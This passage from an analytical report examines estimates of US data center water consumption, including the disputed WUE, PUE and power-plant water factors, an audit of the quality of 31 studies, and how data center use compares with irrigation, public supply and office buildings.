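A WUE of 0.22 would be easier to reach if electricity use grew faster, at least if AI sites with warm liquid cooling made up most of the growth. With 612 TWh of IT electricity, existing sites would not have to change if new ones averaged about 0.14 liters per kWh, which is close to simulated values for dry coolers with evaporative assistance. The low case, however, combines low WUE with slow growth.

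The sector could also grow fast while evaporating a lot of water. In the earlier calculation that assumed chillers and cooling towers for every AI server, the sector's direct water consumption reached about 800 billion liters in 2030, roughly half of the high case.

Cooley and Shimabuku cite Xiao and colleagues' study, the source of the 0.22, for a much higher WUE of about 1.8 at AI data centers. They attribute the high value to the denser heat of AI servers, but density can't explain it by itself, because a kilowatt-hour of electricity produces the same amount of heat in a crowded rack as in a half-empty one. The value is probably high mostly because Xiao and colleagues averaged the best and worst cooling practice.

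The low and high PUEs, 1.04 and 1.75, are both doubtful as national averages. Smith and colleagues expect the average to fall to 1.36 by 2030, so 1.75 would mean a large reversal. A PUE of 1.04 is lower than that of any of the 12 companies and the 1.136 that Smith and colleagues estimate for AI facilities.

The choice of PUE also widens the electricity range. EPRI's scenarios run from roughly 390 to 800 TWh of total electricity, a factor of two. Multiplying the low IT figure of 295 TWh by 1.04 and the high one of 612 TWh by 1.75 gives totals of 307 and 1,071 TWh, a factor of 3.5. The IT figures are more reasonable than these totals. At a PUE of 1.36, LBNL's lowest and highest scenarios for 2030 work out to about 380 and 620 TWh of IT electricity, so 612 is near the top of that range and 295 is well below it.

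**Power plants.** The two EWIFs differ mainly because the low one leaves out hydropower and the high one appears to include a lot of reservoir evaporation. The high figure, 7.6 liters per kilowatt-hour, traces back to a 2003 paper by Torcellini and colleagues. ITIF cites the same paper for an average of about 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour at thermoelectric plants, which suggests that hydropower accounts for most of the 7.6. If the high case also left out hydropower and used 1.8, its total would fall from 9.7 to about 3.5 trillion liters, and the 24-fold gap would shrink to less than ninefold.

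Some published totals are just as high per kilowatt-hour. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Energy, Water Use and Pollution of AI and Data Centers* summarizes a United Nations University report, which estimated that the world's data centers used 448 TWh of electricity last year and that generating it consumed 4.5 trillion liters of water. That is 10 liters per kilowatt-hour, more than the highest value in the US illustration. A worldwide average can differ from a US one, but a number this high is hard to explain unless it includes a lot of evaporation from reservoirs.

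Analysts who agreed on everything else could still differ by a factor of two because of hydropower. LBNL's 2030 reference case implies 243 billion liters of direct consumption, as calculated earlier. Adding indirect consumption for its 649 TWh brings the total to 1.5 trillion liters with Guidi and Dominici's average EWIF of 1.9 liters per kWh, or 3.2 trillion with LBNL's 4.5.

### Where studies get their inputs

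The extreme projections by Xiao et al. and Jha et al. both appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Masanet audited 31 studies, scoring each from 1 to 3 on 14 recommended practices, and found that weak inputs were common.

Ten of the studies relied on Lei and Masanet's simulation model for direct water consumption. Another ten used values that trace back to just two 2016 estimates, one in an LBNL report and one in an article by Heslin for the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organization. Three used recent figures from operators or market directories, and four didn't disclose a source.

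The two 2016 estimates predate the liquid-cooled AI racks that make up much of the projected growth, so they are a poor basis for projecting water use to 2030.

The audit found similar problems with the other inputs. The table's last column shows how many studies used values that didn't match the places, years or technology they covered, or gave too little information to tell.

| Input | Studies that gave no justification | Studies with unrepresentative or uncheckable values |
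|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 52% | Not scored |
| WUE | 57% | 80% |
| PUE | 66% | 76% |
| EWIF | 56% | 67% |

Eleven of the 27 studies of indirect water didn't disclose a PUE. Four others used PUEs that trace back to a 2011 paper. Some studies held WUE and PUE constant throughout long projections, as COMPASS did with its WUEs for Texas.

Power plant data can be even older. Masanet measured the gap between the years of the underlying data and the years to which each study applied them. For fossil and nuclear plants, the gap reached 37 years in Xiao and colleagues' study and 56 years in a 2025 forecast by Herrera and colleagues. The largest gaps in the two Texas studies were only six and seven years, so recent data are available for at least some regions.

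About half of the 31 studies gave a range or scenarios. Just over a third neither calculated nor discussed uncertainty, so their readers saw a single number and weren't told that other reasonable inputs could change it several-fold. Masanet saw no general improvement over time. Peer review has become less common. Of the 18 studies published before 2026, 12 were peer-reviewed, compared with only four of the 13 published in 2026.

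The scores reflect the judgment of one person, who helped develop the simulation model behind ten of the studies and co-wrote LBNL's 2024 report. He published the scoring rules and his reason for each score, so others can check them.

A good score also doesn't mean an estimate is right. Xiao and colleagues' study got the top mark for how well its WUE, PUE and EWIF represent what it models, yet its baseline WUE is higher than that of any company in Han and colleagues' data. Jha and colleagues' projection, a source of the high values, got the lowest mark on all three. Those low marks are another reason to trust the high end of the 24-fold range less than the low end.

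### Data centers beside other water uses

USGS's *Water Use Across the Conterminous United States, Water Years 2010–20* gives averages for the three largest uses, which together make up about 90% of US water withdrawals. The table adds LBNL's estimate of direct data center consumption in 2023. Data center withdrawal is calculated by assuming that sites consume 74% of the water they withdraw, the median that Cooley and Shimabuku found.

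| Use | Withdrawn (MGD) | Consumed (MGD) | Share consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop irrigation | 105,497 | 75,698 | 72% |
| Thermoelectric power (fresh water) | 82,656 | 2,904 | 3.5% |
| Public supply | 35,440 | 4,219 | 12% |
| Data centers, direct | 64 | 48 | 74% |

Most of the water data centers use is already counted in the public supply row. Data centers accounted for about 1.1% of the water consumed from public supplies but 0.2% of the water withdrawn for them. Both percentages are correct, but a writer who doesn't specify consumption or withdrawal can make data centers look six times more or less important.

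Crop irrigation is a better comparison than public supply because it consumes almost the same share of its water as data centers do. On average, irrigation consumes as much water in five and a half hours as US data centers consumed directly in 2023. Masanet mentions that Google compares its on-site consumption with that of irrigated golf courses, which is reasonable for the same reason.

Comparisons with households are usually flawed. EPRI's *Water Usage in Data Centers* equates the 17.4 billion gallons that data centers consumed in 2023 with the annual household water use of over 580,000 Americans, at 82 gallons a day each. But the 82 gallons is intake, not consumption. If people consume about 12% of it, the data centers' consumption equaled that of 4.8 million people. Comparing data center intake with household intake gives about 790,000 people. EPRI's figure is lower than both because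 it compares data center consumption with household intake.

EPRI says that 970 million gallons, the yearly consumption of a 150 MW site with water-cooled chillers, would fill roughly 388 Olympic pools. The correct number is about 1,470, because an Olympic pool 2 meters deep holds 2.5 million liters, or 660,000 gallons. EPRI seems to have divided gallons by liters, which treats each pool as holding 2.5 million gallons. This error is easy to miss when a comparison doesn't state the size of the pool.

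### Under 1% of national consumption

ITIF adds LBNL's direct and indirect estimates for 2023 and concludes that data centers account for less than 1% of US water consumption. As a share of the combined total for the three uses in the table, the figure is 0.76%.

The LBNL and USGS figures aren't fully comparable either, because LBNL's indirect figure includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, while USGS leaves out water that hydropower uses within the river. This mismatch helps explain why LBNL's indirect consumption equals 20% of the water that thermoelectric plants consume in the USGS data, although data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023.

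Spreading the thermoelectric consumption over all US electricity gives about 1 liter per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the 176 TWh that data centers used would add about 127 MGD to their 48 MGD of direct consumption, for a share of about 0.2%. ITIF's conclusion still holds, and the share is smaller when the method is consistent.

It would probably hold in 2030 too. LBNL's reference case, with the same water use per kilowatt-hour on site and at power plants, gives about 650 MGD, or 0.8% of what the three uses consume. The high case in Masanet's illustration would be 8.5%, but most of that comes from the EWIF of 7.6 and so probably from reservoirs. A share that roughly quadruples in seven years is growing fast, even from a very low starting point.

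### Whether the national total matters

Some people argue that data center water use deserves little attention because it is such a small share of the national total. ITIF partly agrees. It says there is "no universal national water problem" and suggests that anyone who mainly wants to save water should also look at less efficient uses, such as golf courses and textile factories. It also thinks water is a convenient argument for people who oppose data centers, and AI, for other reasons.

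Although the share is small, ITIF wants states to review large data center projects by watershed and require operators to report their peak daily water use. It opposes a single national standard, arguing that taking a million gallons from the Potomac poses different risks from taking a million gallons from the High Plains Aquifer.

Cooley and Shimabuku agree that data centers use a small share of the nation's water, but they consider that share the wrong measure for a community deciding whether to accept one. Data centers are geographically concentrated, with 15 states accounting for 80% of their US power demand in 2023. Their water demand also peaks in hot weather. The 1.2 million gallons per day requested in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is about 0.003% of what US public suppliers withdraw, but it was more than half of the local utility's spare capacity.

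The two sides disagree about how much water a typical data center uses. Industry groups, citing a 2024 study from Virginia, say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku compared withdrawals at 65 data centers with a 2012 federal survey of buildings larger than 200,000 square feet. The average office building in the survey withdrew 18,000 gallons a day. They found that 91% of the data centers withdrew more than that, and the median data center withdrew 6.7 times as much. The three largest averaged 3.1 million gallons a day, 172 times the office average.

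Both claims could be true for the sites they cover. Many data centers in Northern Virginia use dry cooling. The 65 sites are mostly large Google and Microsoft sites around the world, and some may be whole campuses. The industry's claim is therefore a poor guide to how much water a large new site will need, and the 65 sites don't show what most data centers use. Comparing withdrawals also understates how much water data centers consume relative to offices, which return about 90% of their water to the sewer.

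The comparison with farming can be useful where a data center and irrigated farms depend on the same river or aquifer, because a small reduction in irrigation could free as much water as the data center consumes. Cutting irrigation wouldn't help a town that lacks treatment or pipe capacity, because the farm water would still need to be treated and delivered.

Analysts could replace the national share with local and seasonal ones if operators published monthly water figures for each site. USGS now models monthly water use for public supply, irrigation and power plants in about 83,000 small watersheds, where it used to estimate water use every five years by county. Its models assign water to the place where people use it, which may not be in the basin it came from. Even so, an analyst with a data center's monthly figures could use the models to estimate the site's share of its watershed's consumption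 in July, for example.
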